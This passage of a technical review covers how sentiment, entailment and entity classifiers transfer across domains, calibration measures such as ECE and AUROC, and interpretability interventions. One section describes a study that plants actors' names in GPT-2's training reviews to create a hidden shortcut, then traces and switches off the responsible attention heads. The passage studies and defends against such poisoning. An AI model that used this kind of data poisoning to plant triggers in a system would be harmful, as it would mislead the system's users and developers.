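| SNLI | MultiNLI (matched) | 92.2% | 88.9% | −3.3 |
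| MultiNLI | Dialogue NLI | 81.7% | 66.9% | −14.8 |

Each row shows only the model with the smallest loss (or largest gain) out of the 19, so a typical model would lose more. For tweets, that was a small model with only 89.1% accuracy on its own source. A developer who picks a model by its source accuracy may therefore do worse than the table shows.

Even so, models transfer much better than they did in the first tests on MultiNLI. The strongest model of 2017 lost more than 11 points going from MultiNLI to SNLI's captions, while the best-transferring model here, a T5 with 11 billion parameters, lost 1.3.

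The two studies agree where they test the same kind of change. A good model loses little accuracy when it moves from one kind of full-length review to another. Yuan and colleagues' T5 model, trained on Amazon, scored 92.7% on IMDB and 89.3% on Yelp, but neither dataset is among the benchmark's targets. They took at most one dataset from each text source and counted Yelp, like Amazon, as product reviews. For film reviews, they chose SST over IMDB because SST was less similar to Amazon and the model lost more accuracy on it. Both teams found substantial losses on ANLI, where the best of Gupta and colleagues' models scored 66.0% on the first round and 49.6% on the third.

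The results disagree most clearly on tweets. Both teams used tweets from the SemEval competitions, but Yuan and colleagues report a loss of 41 points and Gupta and colleagues a loss of 8. IMDB has no neutral label, so Gupta and colleagues presumably tested their IMDB-trained model only on positive and negative tweets. The source datasets and models also differ, and the 8-point loss is a best case. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that much of the 41-point loss comes from neutral tweets, and that models trained on reviews have much less trouble telling positive tweets from negative ones.

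Larger models have also narrowed the gap on some of the edited tests described earlier. Among models with at least 85% source accuracy, the best scores were 94.5% on the crowd workers' revised film reviews and 95.7% on the experts' edits, compared with 84.2% for BERT in 2020. NLI models improved less evenly. On HANS, the best score was 98.9% for lexical overlap but only about 70% for each of the other two heuristics.

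### Fine-tuning a language model on captions

If prompted language models do better on new domains and fine-tuned models do better on the source domain, fine-tuning a language model might give both advantages. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested this on entailment in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 10,000 pairs from SNLI, five times each with different random seeds, and compared them with the same models given a few examples in the prompt instead.

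They sorted the other NLI datasets into two groups. The harder group contains the datasets where the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70%: ANLI, WANLI, a set about causes and effects, and a set of entailments that speakers only imply. The standard group includes MultiNLI, a science dataset and a fact-checking dataset. The table also includes two encoders that they trained on all of SNLI (about 550,000 pairs).

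| Model | SNLI (source) | Harder targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 92.6% | 42.6% | 76.9% |
| DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 93.1% | 48.4% | 79.5% |

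Fine-tuning raised Gemini's accuracy on captions by 10 points and lowered its accuracy on the harder targets by 11. GPT-4o-mini gained 7 points on captions and lost 5 on the harder targets. On the standard targets, GPT-4o-mini lost 3 points and Gemini gained 2, so fine-tuning does not always hurt accuracy outside the source domain.

Sorting the datasets by the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini's score makes that model's loss on the harder group look somewhat worse than on a random selection. This can't explain Gemini's loss, which was twice as large even though its scores weren't used in the sorting. Memorization might explain some of it. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that some of the test sets may have been in the language models' training data, and fine-tuning could have weakened that memorization.

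The four fine-tuned models score within 0.7 points of each other on SNLI, but between 42.6% and 65.9% on the harder targets. As with the hundred BERT models on HANS, scores on the source test don't help in choosing a model.

Stacey and colleagues then tried to reduce the loss by replacing a small part of the 10,000 training pairs. Adding pairs on which the fine-tuned model was uncertain raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the harder targets by 1.5 points, though an author who checked 50 of these pairs disagreed with 24% of their labels. Adding longer, more complex pairs that the language model itself had written raised accuracy on the harder targets to 60.9% for GPT-4o-mini and 68.7% for Gemini, still below the 64.8% and 76.9% they scored when prompted without fine-tuning. On the standard targets, simple synthetic pairs brought GPT-4o-mini back to 83.3%, about where it had been before fine-tuning.

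### Praise in complaints, and complaints in praise

Few of these tests show which texts cause the errors. Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026), in *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, read the misclassified reviews and found many that resemble the walkout sentence. They used 500 Amazon reviews in Japanese and 500 in French, half positive (4 or 5 stars) and half negative (1 or 2 stars).

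One of their models was mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder trained for entailment. It classified each review by the method Yin and colleagues proposed, with one hypothesis for each label. The other three were language models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted in February 2026 for a one-word answer.

| Reviews | mDeBERTa: errors | Language models: errors |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, negative | 39 of 250 | 6–8 of 250 |
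| Japanese, positive | 19 of 250 | 11–14 of 250 |
| French, negative | 19 of 250 | 2 of 250 |
| French, positive | 20 of 250 | 14–21 of 250 |

In Japanese, the encoder mistook complaints for praise twice as often as the reverse. Rajiv and colleagues judged that 38 of the 39 complaints it missed used indirect or positive wording, such as "The design is good, but...", before describing a fault. They suggest that the wording of such reviews gives too little support to the hypothesis "The sentiment is negative".

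Each language model misclassified six or seven of these 39 reviews (82–85% accuracy). None missed more than eight negative Japanese reviews in total, so nearly all their errors were on reviews that the encoder also missed. Some of those reviews may be hard for anyone to recognize as complaints, or may have a star rating that doesn't match the text.

In French, the language models made the opposite mistake. They missed almost no complaints but labelled 14 to 21 satisfied reviews as negative. Between 67% and 79% of these contained words such as "mais" (but), "problème" or "malheureusement" (unfortunately). Rajiv and colleagues conclude that the models gave such words too much weight and overlooked the reviewer's general satisfaction.

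The imbalances are statistically significant, but the explanations are less certain. The authors coded the errors themselves, without a formal procedure, and do not report how often the same features appear in reviews that the models classified correctly. "Mais" is a very common word, and polite or indirect wording may be common in Japanese complaints generally. The encoder may also have made more errors in Japanese because XNLI, one of its two NLI training sets, includes French but not Japanese. That would not explain why most of those errors were complaints classified as praise.

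The labels are uncertain too. A four-star review that mostly lists problems counts as positive, even if a reader who could not see the stars would call it negative. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, November 2026) found the same difficulty in short English extracts from film reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes. Current language models agreed with 92.25% to 95.25% of the labels, and most of the disagreements were over extracts that mixed praise and blame. One such extract, "light, cute and forgettable", is labelled positive because the label comes from the critic's rating of the whole film. Two of the models called it negative because "forgettable" outweighs the mild praise, and many readers would agree. When models score this high, a difference of two or three points between domains could come from the labels as easily as from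 the models.

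## Measurements of confidence under shift

Tests on new domains mostly measure accuracy, but the harm from errors also depends on the probabilities the classifier assigns to its wrong labels. A classifier that loses 15 points of accuracy on tweets, with a matching drop in confidence, may do less harm than one that loses 5 points while its confidence stays at 0.95.

### Calibration and ranking

To compute the expected calibration error, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. They take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, then average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

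ECE = Σ (n_b / n) |acc_b − conf_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, n is the total, acc_b is the share of the bin's predictions that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence.

Suppose a model labels 100 target texts. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.95 and gets 45 right, so its accuracy is 0.75 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.65 and gets 26 right, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

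Fifteen of the 100 labels are wrong at a confidence of 0.95, but the average does not show this. A model that gave all 100 texts a confidence of 0.65 and got 77 right would also have an ECE of 0.12, though it would be underconfident and make no confident errors.

Calibration also does not show whether errors get lower confidence than correct answers. The usual measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every error has lower confidence than every correct answer, and 0.5 means confidence separates the two no better than chance.

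The example has 71 correct answers and 29 errors, which makes 2,059 pairs of one correct answer and one error. The correct answer has higher confidence in 45 × 14 = 630 pairs, and the two tie in 45 × 15 + 26 × 14 = 1,039. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (630 + 519.5) / 2,059, or 0.56. Replacing every 0.95 with 0.75 would reduce the ECE to zero but leave the AUROC at 0.56, because the order of the answers would not change. Someone checking the least confident answers first would still find errors only slightly faster than by checking at random.

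### Weak points of the ECE

Averaging within bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose the bin from 0.9 to 1.0 holds 50 predictions with confidence 0.92, of which 49 are right, and 50 with confidence 0.98, of which 46 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the gap between them is zero, even though the more confident predictions are wrong more often.

In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) show that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the unbinned calibration error without assumptions about the data, however large the sample. They propose a substitute for two-label tasks. It sorts the texts by predicted probability, subtracts each text's predicted probability from its true label (1 or 0), and averages the products of neighbouring differences. Neighbours have almost the same predicted probability, so the result approximates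 the squared calibration gap. On average, it never exceeds the true value, and it falls far short only when the gap varies sharply from one confidence level to the next.

A model that gives every text the same confidence can have an ECE of zero. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) therefore relies mainly on log loss and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes. It uses the ECE only as a secondary check.

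Ambiguous texts cause a different problem, because ECE treats each text as having one valid label. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) points out that training on the majority label penalizes any probability given to the others, so classifiers put most of their probability on one label. If three of five annotators choose the same label, predicting it with 0.95 confidence counts as a success, even though the other two annotators disagreed.

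### BERT and RoBERTa on unfamiliar genres

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) trained four models on SNLI's photo captions and tested them on MultiNLI's other genres. Two of the models, DA and ESIM, are older networks without BERT's large-scale pretraining. The table gives averages over five training runs, with ECE in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, SNLI | ECE, SNLI | Accuracy, MultiNLI | ECE, MultiNLI |
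|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 84.63% | 1.02 | 57.12% | 8.79 |
| ESIM | 88.32% | 1.33 | 60.91% | 12.78 |
| BERT | 90.04% | 2.54 | 73.52% | 7.03 |
| RoBERTa | 91.23% | 1.93 | 78.79% | 3.62 |

BERT's accuracy fell by 16.5 points from SNLI to MultiNLI, but its ECE rose by only 4.5 points, so its average confidence must have fallen too. Average confidence differs from accuracy by at most the ECE, which means BERT's average confidence was at least 87.5% on SNLI and at most 80.6% on MultiNLI. RoBERTa lost less accuracy, and its ECE on MultiNLI was about half of BERT's.

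Good calibration in the source domain did not transfer, as the two models with the lowest ECE on SNLI had the highest on MultiNLI. The drop in accuracy does not reliably predict the rise in ECE either. Desai and Durrett trained BERT to recognize paraphrases among Quora questions and tested it on tweets. Its accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, but its ECE rose from 2.71 to 8.51, a larger increase than from SNLI to MultiNLI.

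These models are now old, and the results do not include AUROC or a count of confident errors. Desai and Durrett left out sentiment because they wanted tasks where accuracy drops sharply outside the source domain.

### Models that return label probabilities in one pass

Some recent language models take an input, a question and a list of permitted answers, and return a probability for each answer in a single pass, without generating text. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested seven of these models on 300 SNLI pairs and 300 HANS pairs, among other data. The last column covers the 86 HANS pairs where the constituent heuristic fails because the premise contains the hypothesis as a clause but does not entail it.

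| Model (size in its name) | Accuracy, SNLI | ECE, SNLI | Accuracy, HANS | ECE, HANS | Accuracy on the 86 traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya-421M | 96.0% | 0.052 | 73.7% | 0.178 | 16.3% |
| Tev1-0.8B | 86.7% | 0.037 | 67.7% | 0.189 | 20.9% |
| d1-3B | 91.7% | 0.071 | 94.3% | 0.064 | 88.4% |
| Tev1-4B | 93.3% | 0.029 | 93.3% | 0.030 | 88.4% |
| Nimble-9B | 93.7% | 0.024 | 89.3% | 0.087 | 73.3% |
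| Clef-Flash-9B | 88.3% | 0.069 | 92.3% | 0.075 | 95.3% |
| Clef-27B | 92.3% | 0.049 | 92.3% | 0.025 | 89.5% |

Laya-421M was the most accurate model on SNLI and the least accurate on the traps. Those 86 pairs accounted for 72 of its 79 errors on HANS and 68 of Tev1-0.8B's 97. Both models did much better on the other two heuristics, getting 81% to 99% of the lexical overlap pairs and 85% to 87% of the subsequence pairs right.

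Delaunay describes both small models as overconfident on HANS. If overconfidence accounts for all of Laya-421M's ECE, its average confidence was about 0.92. Its average confidence on its errors would then be at least 0.68, the value if all 221 of its correct answers had a confidence of 1. The published results do not include confidence on the traps alone.

The small models' confidence also became less useful for finding errors. Delaunay measured this with a score that is 0 when every error has lower confidence than every correct answer. The score rose from 0.019 on SNLI to 0.084 on HANS for Laya-421M, and from 0.023 to 0.136 for Tev1-0.8B. The models with at least 3 billion parameters scored between 0.010 and 0.040 on HANS.

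The models differ in design and training as well as size, so the table alone does not show that size caused the difference in results. The closest comparison is between the two Tev1 models, which share a developer and a family of base models. The larger one got 88% of the traps right and the smaller one 21%.

With 300 items, only large differences are reliable. The 95% interval for Laya-421M's ECE runs from 0.03 to 0.07 on SNLI and from 0.13 to 0.22 on HANS, so that increase is real. Many of the differences among the larger models are within the margin of error. Small samples also tend to inflate ECE. In a bin of 30 predictions at 0.9 confidence, a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy differs from 0.9 by about 0.04 on average, and these differences don't cancel out because ECE uses their absolute values. The overall HANS figures also depend on the sample's composition, because 160 of the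 300 pairs test the constituent heuristic.

Delaunay also tested ordinary language models, whose calibration depended heavily on how Delaunay obtained their probabilities. On the same SNLI pairs, Gemma4-8B had an ECE of 0.286 when Delaunay read its probabilities from a single answer letter, and 0.039 when the model wrote out probabilities along with the words that supported its answer. On HANS, the written probabilities had the higher ECE, at 0.212 compared with 0.144 for the letter.

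### A "confidence" field that is not a probability

The single-pass models also return a number called "confidence". Delaunay found that the software running them, Ollama, computes it from the label probabilities alone:

c = (p_max − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K),

where p_max is the largest probability and K is the number of labels. It is 0 when all the labels are equally likely and 1 when one label has all the probability. An earlier release used a different formula, based on entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the current formula gives 0.844 and the earlier one 0.632. A program that accepted answers above 0.7 would have rejected this answer before the update and accepted it afterwards, with no change in the model.

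With a fixed number of labels, the current formula ranks answers exactly as the largest probability does. It gives the wrong value when a user merges labels, as HANS requires for "neutral" and "contradiction". If a model gives 0.40 to "entailment" and 0.30 to each of the others, the merged label "not entailment" becomes the answer, with a probability of 0.60. The field still shows 0.10, because Ollama computed it from the 0.40. As a result, the field was worse than the merged probability at ranking errors on HANS for all seven models.

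### Better calibration with worse ranking

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) show how far calibration and ranking can diverge on a different task. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, they trained BERT to find the names of people, organizations and places in US company filings, then tested it on about 300 sentences each from filings, financial news and general tweets.

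| Test text | F1 | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings (source) | 70.3 | 0.102 | 0.922 |
| Financial news | 38.3 | 0.071 | 0.633 |
| Tweets | 24.1 | 0.074 | 0.615 |

BERT's ECE improved under shift, but its confidence became much worse at separating right names from wrong ones, falling most of the way to chance. On the news, only 39% of the names it extracted were right, so with an ECE of 0.071 its average confidence can't have been much above 46%. Its confidence had fallen roughly in line with its accuracy.

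Zheng and colleagues also trained a small generative model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and measured its confidence by sampling five outputs and counting how many contained a given name. This vote share had an ECE of only 0.10 to 0.12 in all three domains. On news and tweets, however, accuracy fell in the highest vote-share bin. In the tweet outputs, they found that the model kept extracting prominent capitalized words as names in all five samples. A model that consistently follows a surface cue such as capitalization will produce the same answer in every sample, even when that answer is wrong.

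Finding names differs from labelling whole texts, and Zheng and colleagues warn that an ECE from 300 sentences can be unstable. But the fall in AUROC is too large for the sample size to matter much. AUROC fell less for the generative model when they used the probability of the name itself, with scores of 0.801 on filings, 0.690 on news and 0.721 on tweets. Although the generative model was less accurate in the source domain, its confidence predicted errors better outside it.

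### Sentiment

Few researchers have measured the confidence of sentiment models outside their source domain. In *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, Shroff (2026) applied a RoBERTa model trained on tweets to 5,000 Yelp reviews. The model classified 82.2% correctly, with an ECE of 0.056, but the 4,300 predictions with a confidence of at least 0.6 included about 477 errors, more than half of all its errors. A threshold of 0.6 is low, and Shroff does not report how many errors were above 0.9. Some of the 477 errors may be "neutral" answers, which the model can give but which are never correct for these reviews. Without an ECE for the same model on tweets, the effect of the shift is unknown.

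Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, tested shift more directly by training BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on one set of reviews and testing them on another, using IMDB, Yelp and short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. After a standard correction fitted on source reviews, calibration tended to be worst for models trained on Yelp and tested on film reviews. It was better in the opposite direction, perhaps because Yelp reviews are easier to classify. Moreo's figures can't be compared directly with an ordinary ECE because they square the gap between confidence and accuracy and multiply the result by 100, so a gap of 10 points in every bin counts as 1.

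Language models can be much worse calibrated. *SupportCal* (2026) tested six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on the sentiment of tweets. Even after corrections that need no labels, their ECE was between 11 and 22 points. The test had no second domain for comparison, so this result does not measure the effect of shift either.

Sarcasm may cause confident errors because it often uses words of praise to criticize. Shroff found that the RoBERTa model's average confidence was 0.741 on 867 sarcastic tweets and 0.770 on 2,601 others. The difference is statistically significant, but the test statistic implies that a random non-sarcastic tweet gets higher confidence than a random sarcastic one only about 55% of the time. Shroff nevertheless takes the difference as a reliable sign of uncertainty. The tweets have no sentiment labels, so the number the model misclassified is unknown.

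### When average calibration is reassuring

A change of domain need not damage calibration. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that, under covariate shift, a model's calibration at a given confidence level stays the same if and only if the average true probability of the label among texts given that confidence is the same in both domains. Their experiments use images, but the proof does not depend on the type of data.

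As an invented example, suppose a sentiment model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 both for plain praise, which is positive 99% of the time, and for praise followed by "but", which is positive 59% of the time. If 90% of the source texts with this score are plain praise, the share of positives is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95, so the model is calibrated at that level. It would stay calibrated on a target domain with different products but the same mix. If half the target texts with this score contain "but", the share of positives falls to 0.79.

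The weakness already exists in the source domain. Of 1,000 source texts at this confidence, the model misclassifies 50, and 41 of those are among the 100 texts with a "but". Measuring calibration on all the texts together can't reveal this, but measuring it separately for texts with "but" would, as long as someone thinks to check that construction and has enough labelled examples.

Whether the average is good enough also depends on how the predictions are used. Moreo notes that averaging the probabilities of a classifier calibrated for the target domain gives an accurate estimate of the share of positive texts. A shop that wants to know what share of its customers are satisfied can rely on that average, even if the errors cluster in one construction. If the shop uses the labels to decide which complaints to answer, customers who praise the design before describing a fault are the most likely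 to get no reply.

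## Studies of the model's internals, and of switching parts off

A classifier that labels the walkout sentence positive may have failed to compute what "I left after an hour" implies, or it may have computed this and still given more weight to "good". The output is the same in both cases, but switching off part of a frozen model can recover the right answer only if the model has already computed it.

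### Hidden states, attention heads and interventions

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, called its hidden state, and updates that vector at each layer. Each layer splits attention, the weighted averaging described earlier, among several heads, each with its own weights. MLP layers process each token's hidden state separately. Because the heads and MLP layers all add their outputs to the hidden state, researchers can estimate how much each one contributed to the final scores.

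Finding information in a hidden state does not prove that the model uses it. Researchers test whether it does with a causal intervention, in which they change one internal state, keep the input the same, and see whether the output changes.

### How much of the wording remains

Rewording can change a model's answer partly because hidden states encode the words as well as the meaning. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, measured this with sets of three sentences. In one set, the original is "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the paraphrase is "The building contains the parked motorcycle", and the distractor is the original with "inside" changed to "outside". A layer passes if its vectors for the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to its vector for the distractor.

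They ran 125,000 such comparisons on statements of fact and 4,752 on image captions, using versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 and two models built to measure similarity of meaning. Failures occurred throughout the networks, though less often in later layers. The similarity models were nearly perfect on the facts, where the distractor names a different person or place, but did poorly on captions in which only an attribute or a relation changed. BERTScore, a standard measure of summary quality, has the same weakness. On 64% of documents, it scored a distractor that was not a summary at least as high as the real summary.

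Results were often worst around 40–60% of the way through the network, where simple classifiers also had the most trouble identifying the original token. The ease of reading off the exact words therefore does not fully explain the failures. Rizwan and colleagues describe these tests as diagnostic and do not claim to have found a cause. A sentiment or NLI classifier could still rely on the small part of the vector that separates "inside" from "outside".

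Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, swapped hidden states between sentences with different sentiment. In the first four of GPT-2's twelve layers, the effect of a sentiment word hardly depended on the words around it. Negation and sarcasm had their largest effects in the last layer, though this may be partly an artefact, because Hatua's sentiment classifier based its predictions on the final layer. Still, the results suggest that GPT-2 first represents "good" as positive and makes any correction for context in later layers.

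### Actors' names planted in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, traced a cue from the input to the label. They trained GPT-2 on two-sentence extracts from IMDB reviews and planted one actor's name in positive extracts and another's in negative ones. Planting the names in 0.3% of the training extracts lowered accuracy by 33 points when a name appeared in a review of the opposite sentiment. At 1%, the model got nearly all such reviews wrong.

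To find the components responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues ran each review three times. The first run used the planted name. The second used a random name of the same length and gender, and they stored the model's internal states. The third repeated the first, but with one component's output replaced by the stored version. Replacing the outputs of a few attention heads in the last two layers changed the label scores most, and they call these label heads. These heads gave a planted name more attention than a random one, and the information they picked up came mainly from the first MLP layer.

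They then copied this pathway's activity from reviews with the negative name into reviews with a random name. This reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% of its effect on negative ones, so the rest comes through other pathways.

Eshuijs and colleagues conclude that the model makes decisions before it has processed the whole review. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the state at an actor's name cannot reflect anything that comes later. In the walkout sentence, the state at either "good" contains no information about leaving. However, the label heads act at the end of the prompt, when the whole review is available, so only the word's contribution to the final answer is fixed early. BERT processes text in both directions, so this part of the explanation doesn't apply to it.

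### Head-based Token Attribution

Eshuijs and colleagues turned this finding into a way of detecting cues, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It has four steps:

1. At the last position in the prompt, measure how far each head's output pushes the score of one label above the other. Keep the heads with a large effect in either direction.
2. For each input token, take the hidden state that the head receives and apply the head's own weights to it. Measure how far the result would favour one label.
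3. Multiply that number by the attention the head gives the token.
4. Add up the products over the selected heads.

As a formula, the score of token i is

HTA(i) = Σ A_i · LD(x_i W),

where the sum runs over the selected heads, A_i is the attention to the token, x_i is its hidden state, W is the head's weight matrix, and LD is the difference between the two label scores. If a head gives "good" 40% of its attention and the label difference there is 5, the word adds 2.0 to the log-odds of "positive", ignoring a rescaling step. That is the same as its invented weight in the additive model.

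HTA needs to run the model only once, whereas LIME, a common alternative, needs to run it on at least a thousand altered copies of the text. Both methods separated planted names from random ones well, but HTA left a wider gap between the two groups' scores, which makes it easier to set a threshold.

HTA doesn't show whether a cue is misleading. In one negative review without a planted name, the top-scoring word was "good", from a remark that two stars together "should be good already". In another, it was the "10" in "4/10", which is strong evidence of a bad review. HTA can also point to the wrong token. A model may store information about a whole sentence at the full stop, which would then get the high score.

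### Switching the label heads off

Eshuijs and colleagues then switched off the heads that HTA had selected, without retraining the model. The table gives its accuracy before and after.

| Reviews | Name in the review | Heads on | Heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Original | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive | Planted in negative reviews | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Positive | Planted in positive reviews | 97.7% | 89.4% |
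| Negative | Original | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative | Planted in positive reviews | 31.6% | 61.8% |
| Negative | Planted in negative reviews | 88.7% | 74.8% |

The average loss caused by a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, and performance on ordinary reviews barely dropped. The negative name afterwards caused almost no loss on positive reviews, but the positive name still caused a loss of 11 points on negative reviews, a case that resembles the word "good" appearing in a complaint.

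An actor's name is also an easy target because it is irrelevant, so removing its influence takes away nothing the model needs. The influence of the planted names was also unusually concentrated in few components. When Eshuijs and colleagues planted the names less often, more components took part, and the most important head no longer distinguished planted names from random ones. A cue that a model has picked up from ordinary text may also be spread across more components. Later heads can also compensate for those that researchers switch off. The results cover only accuracy, so they don't show whether the remaining errors were confident.

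### Negation that the model has already processed

There is good evidence that language models can compute the right answer to a negated prompt and then override it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", with and without "not". The models scored the right answer higher on 92–97% of the plain prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones. Yet adding "not" moved the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of cases.

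The researchers traced many of the errors to attention in the middle and later layers, which favoured words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog". They disabled this attention from a chosen layer onwards by letting the last token attend only to itself and to the start of the prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% for Llama 3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% for Mistral, with little loss on plain prompts. These are the best results over the layers they tried, so a layer chosen in advance might do worse. The choice also needs care because, in Llama, attention around layer 14 carries the negation and the attention that overrides it is only about three layers later.

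Even with the best setting, the model got about a third of the negated prompts wrong. The task was to complete a sentence, so the same intervention may not help with sentiment or NLI.

### Models that combine polarity correctly

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, the models' mistakes came from a rule that ignores how two sentences relate. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of two frozen models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, which mostly judge that relation correctly for simple sentences. In a typical example, the premise is "John did not visit PlaceA" and the hypothesis is "John visited PlaceA". The model answers "true" for entailment, "false" for contradiction or "cannot be determined" for neutral.

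They propose that the model keeps track of two things. One is whether the sentences describe the same event (m = 1) or not (m = 0). The other is their relative polarity, ρ. With +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, ρ is the product of the two values. The answer depends on

r = m · ρ,

with +1 for "true", −1 for "false" and 0 for "cannot be determined". Two negated sentences about the same event give (−1) × (−1) = +1, so the answer is "true". A shortcut that treats every "not" as a sign of contradiction would get this wrong.

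To test the proposal, Doan and colleagues searched the hidden states for a small set of directions that carries ρ. They ran the model on two prompts and copied the part of the state along those directions from one run into the other, leaving the rest unchanged. If those directions carry ρ, the answer should reverse when the copied value is the opposite of the original and stay the same when the two values match. The table shows how often these predictions held when they copied that part of the state at the end of the hypothesis.

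| Source of the copied state | Expected answer | Phi-4 Mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same event, same ρ | Preserved | 85.5% | 98.4% |
| Same event, opposite ρ | Reversed | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Different events, same ρ | Preserved | 13.5% | 11.0% |
| Different events, opposite ρ | Reversed | 99.6% | 99.9% |

When the copied state came from a pair about the same event, the swap nearly always worked as predicted. It also worked when the source had both polarities flipped, which leaves ρ unchanged, so the state does not simply record the presence of "not". When the state came from a pair about different events, the answer usually reversed regardless of the value of ρ. The model may not compute ρ when the events don't match.

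The directions transferred to other wordings without refitting. Although "failed to" contains no negation word, copying the state from a "did not" prompt into a "failed to" prompt had the expected effect in 98% of cases for Phi-4 Mini and 99.5% for Qwen3-8B. But for matching events, ρ is the same as the choice between "true" and "false", so the transfer may show only that both wordings lead to the same decision. Swapping the state that records whether the premise itself is negated was less reliable. On the hardest check, it worked on "failed to" prompts in only 50% of cases for Phi-4 Mini and 64% for Qwen3-8B.

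On 620 natural pairs from MultiNLI, Qwen3-8B answered 80.2% correctly and Phi-4 Mini 54.8%. Swapping ρ at the answer position still moved the preference between "true" and "false" in the expected direction 84–95% of the time. Moving an answer from "cannot be determined" to one of the other two worked only about 65% of the time. Doan and colleagues suggest that matching events may be the bottleneck in natural text. Word overlap could mislead a model at that same step.

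A model can use "not" correctly by combining it with the other sentence, and erasing the word's influence would break that calculation. Doan and colleagues provide little evidence about models that fail, because they did not further analyse Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which answered "true" to almost everything.

### Steering away from a cue

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it runs, usually by adding a vector to the hidden states or by scaling certain attention heads. It has improved classification only slightly. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying syntax-related heads in Gemma 3 1B by half raised accuracy on HANS from 52.3% to 54.9%, where random guessing scores 50%.

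Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, compared two ways of steering hidden states on medical records, where changing one gender word can change a model's diagnosis. Both needed training pairs built around the cue. One method fixed 3 more predictions than it broke, and the other 19. Sakib and colleagues' own method fixed 146 more than it broke on the same records, without knowing the cue. It reads which answer the model favours at an early and a late layer, then adjusts the output scores:

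- If both layers favour the same answer and the preference has grown enough, it reinforces that answer.
- If the preference has not grown enough, it pushes against an early "yes".
- If the layers disagree, it changes nothing.

On the full set, it fixed 17.7% of the errors and broke 1.3% of the correct answers. Correct answers are much more common than errors, so those rates imply about 390 fixes and 190 new errors in roughly 17,000 predictions, a net accuracy gain of just over one percentage point.

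The method is also poorly suited to confident errors. Sakib and colleagues explain that in most errors where the preference grows, the layers favour the right answer but the model generates a different one. If "good" made the layers increasingly favour "positive" for the walkout sentence, the method would reinforce the mistake.

An intervention developed on source text may not work on target text either. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interventions on internal features often affect several behaviours at once and have inconsistent effects on similar inputs. They cite a feature linked to refusals that researchers found using chat text but that did not carry over to web text. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026), switching off selected attention heads reduced the model's measured sensitivity to negation on the study's own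 sentences but slightly increased it on another test set.

### Why "good" can't simply be silenced

All these interventions require access to the model's internals, which rules out language models available only through a commercial service. Switching off a cue also requires knowing which cue is misleading.

Sentiment words are a bad target for removal because they usually indicate the correct label. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, found a single direction in the hidden states that tracks how positive or negative a text is. Removing it at every layer lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 5.5 points for Llama-3-8B, 15.8 for Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 for Qwen3-8B, which fell to 50.5%, about the same as guessing. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than a point on average. The direction covers sentiment in general, so these results don't show how much accuracy would drop if a single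 word such as "good" were silenced.

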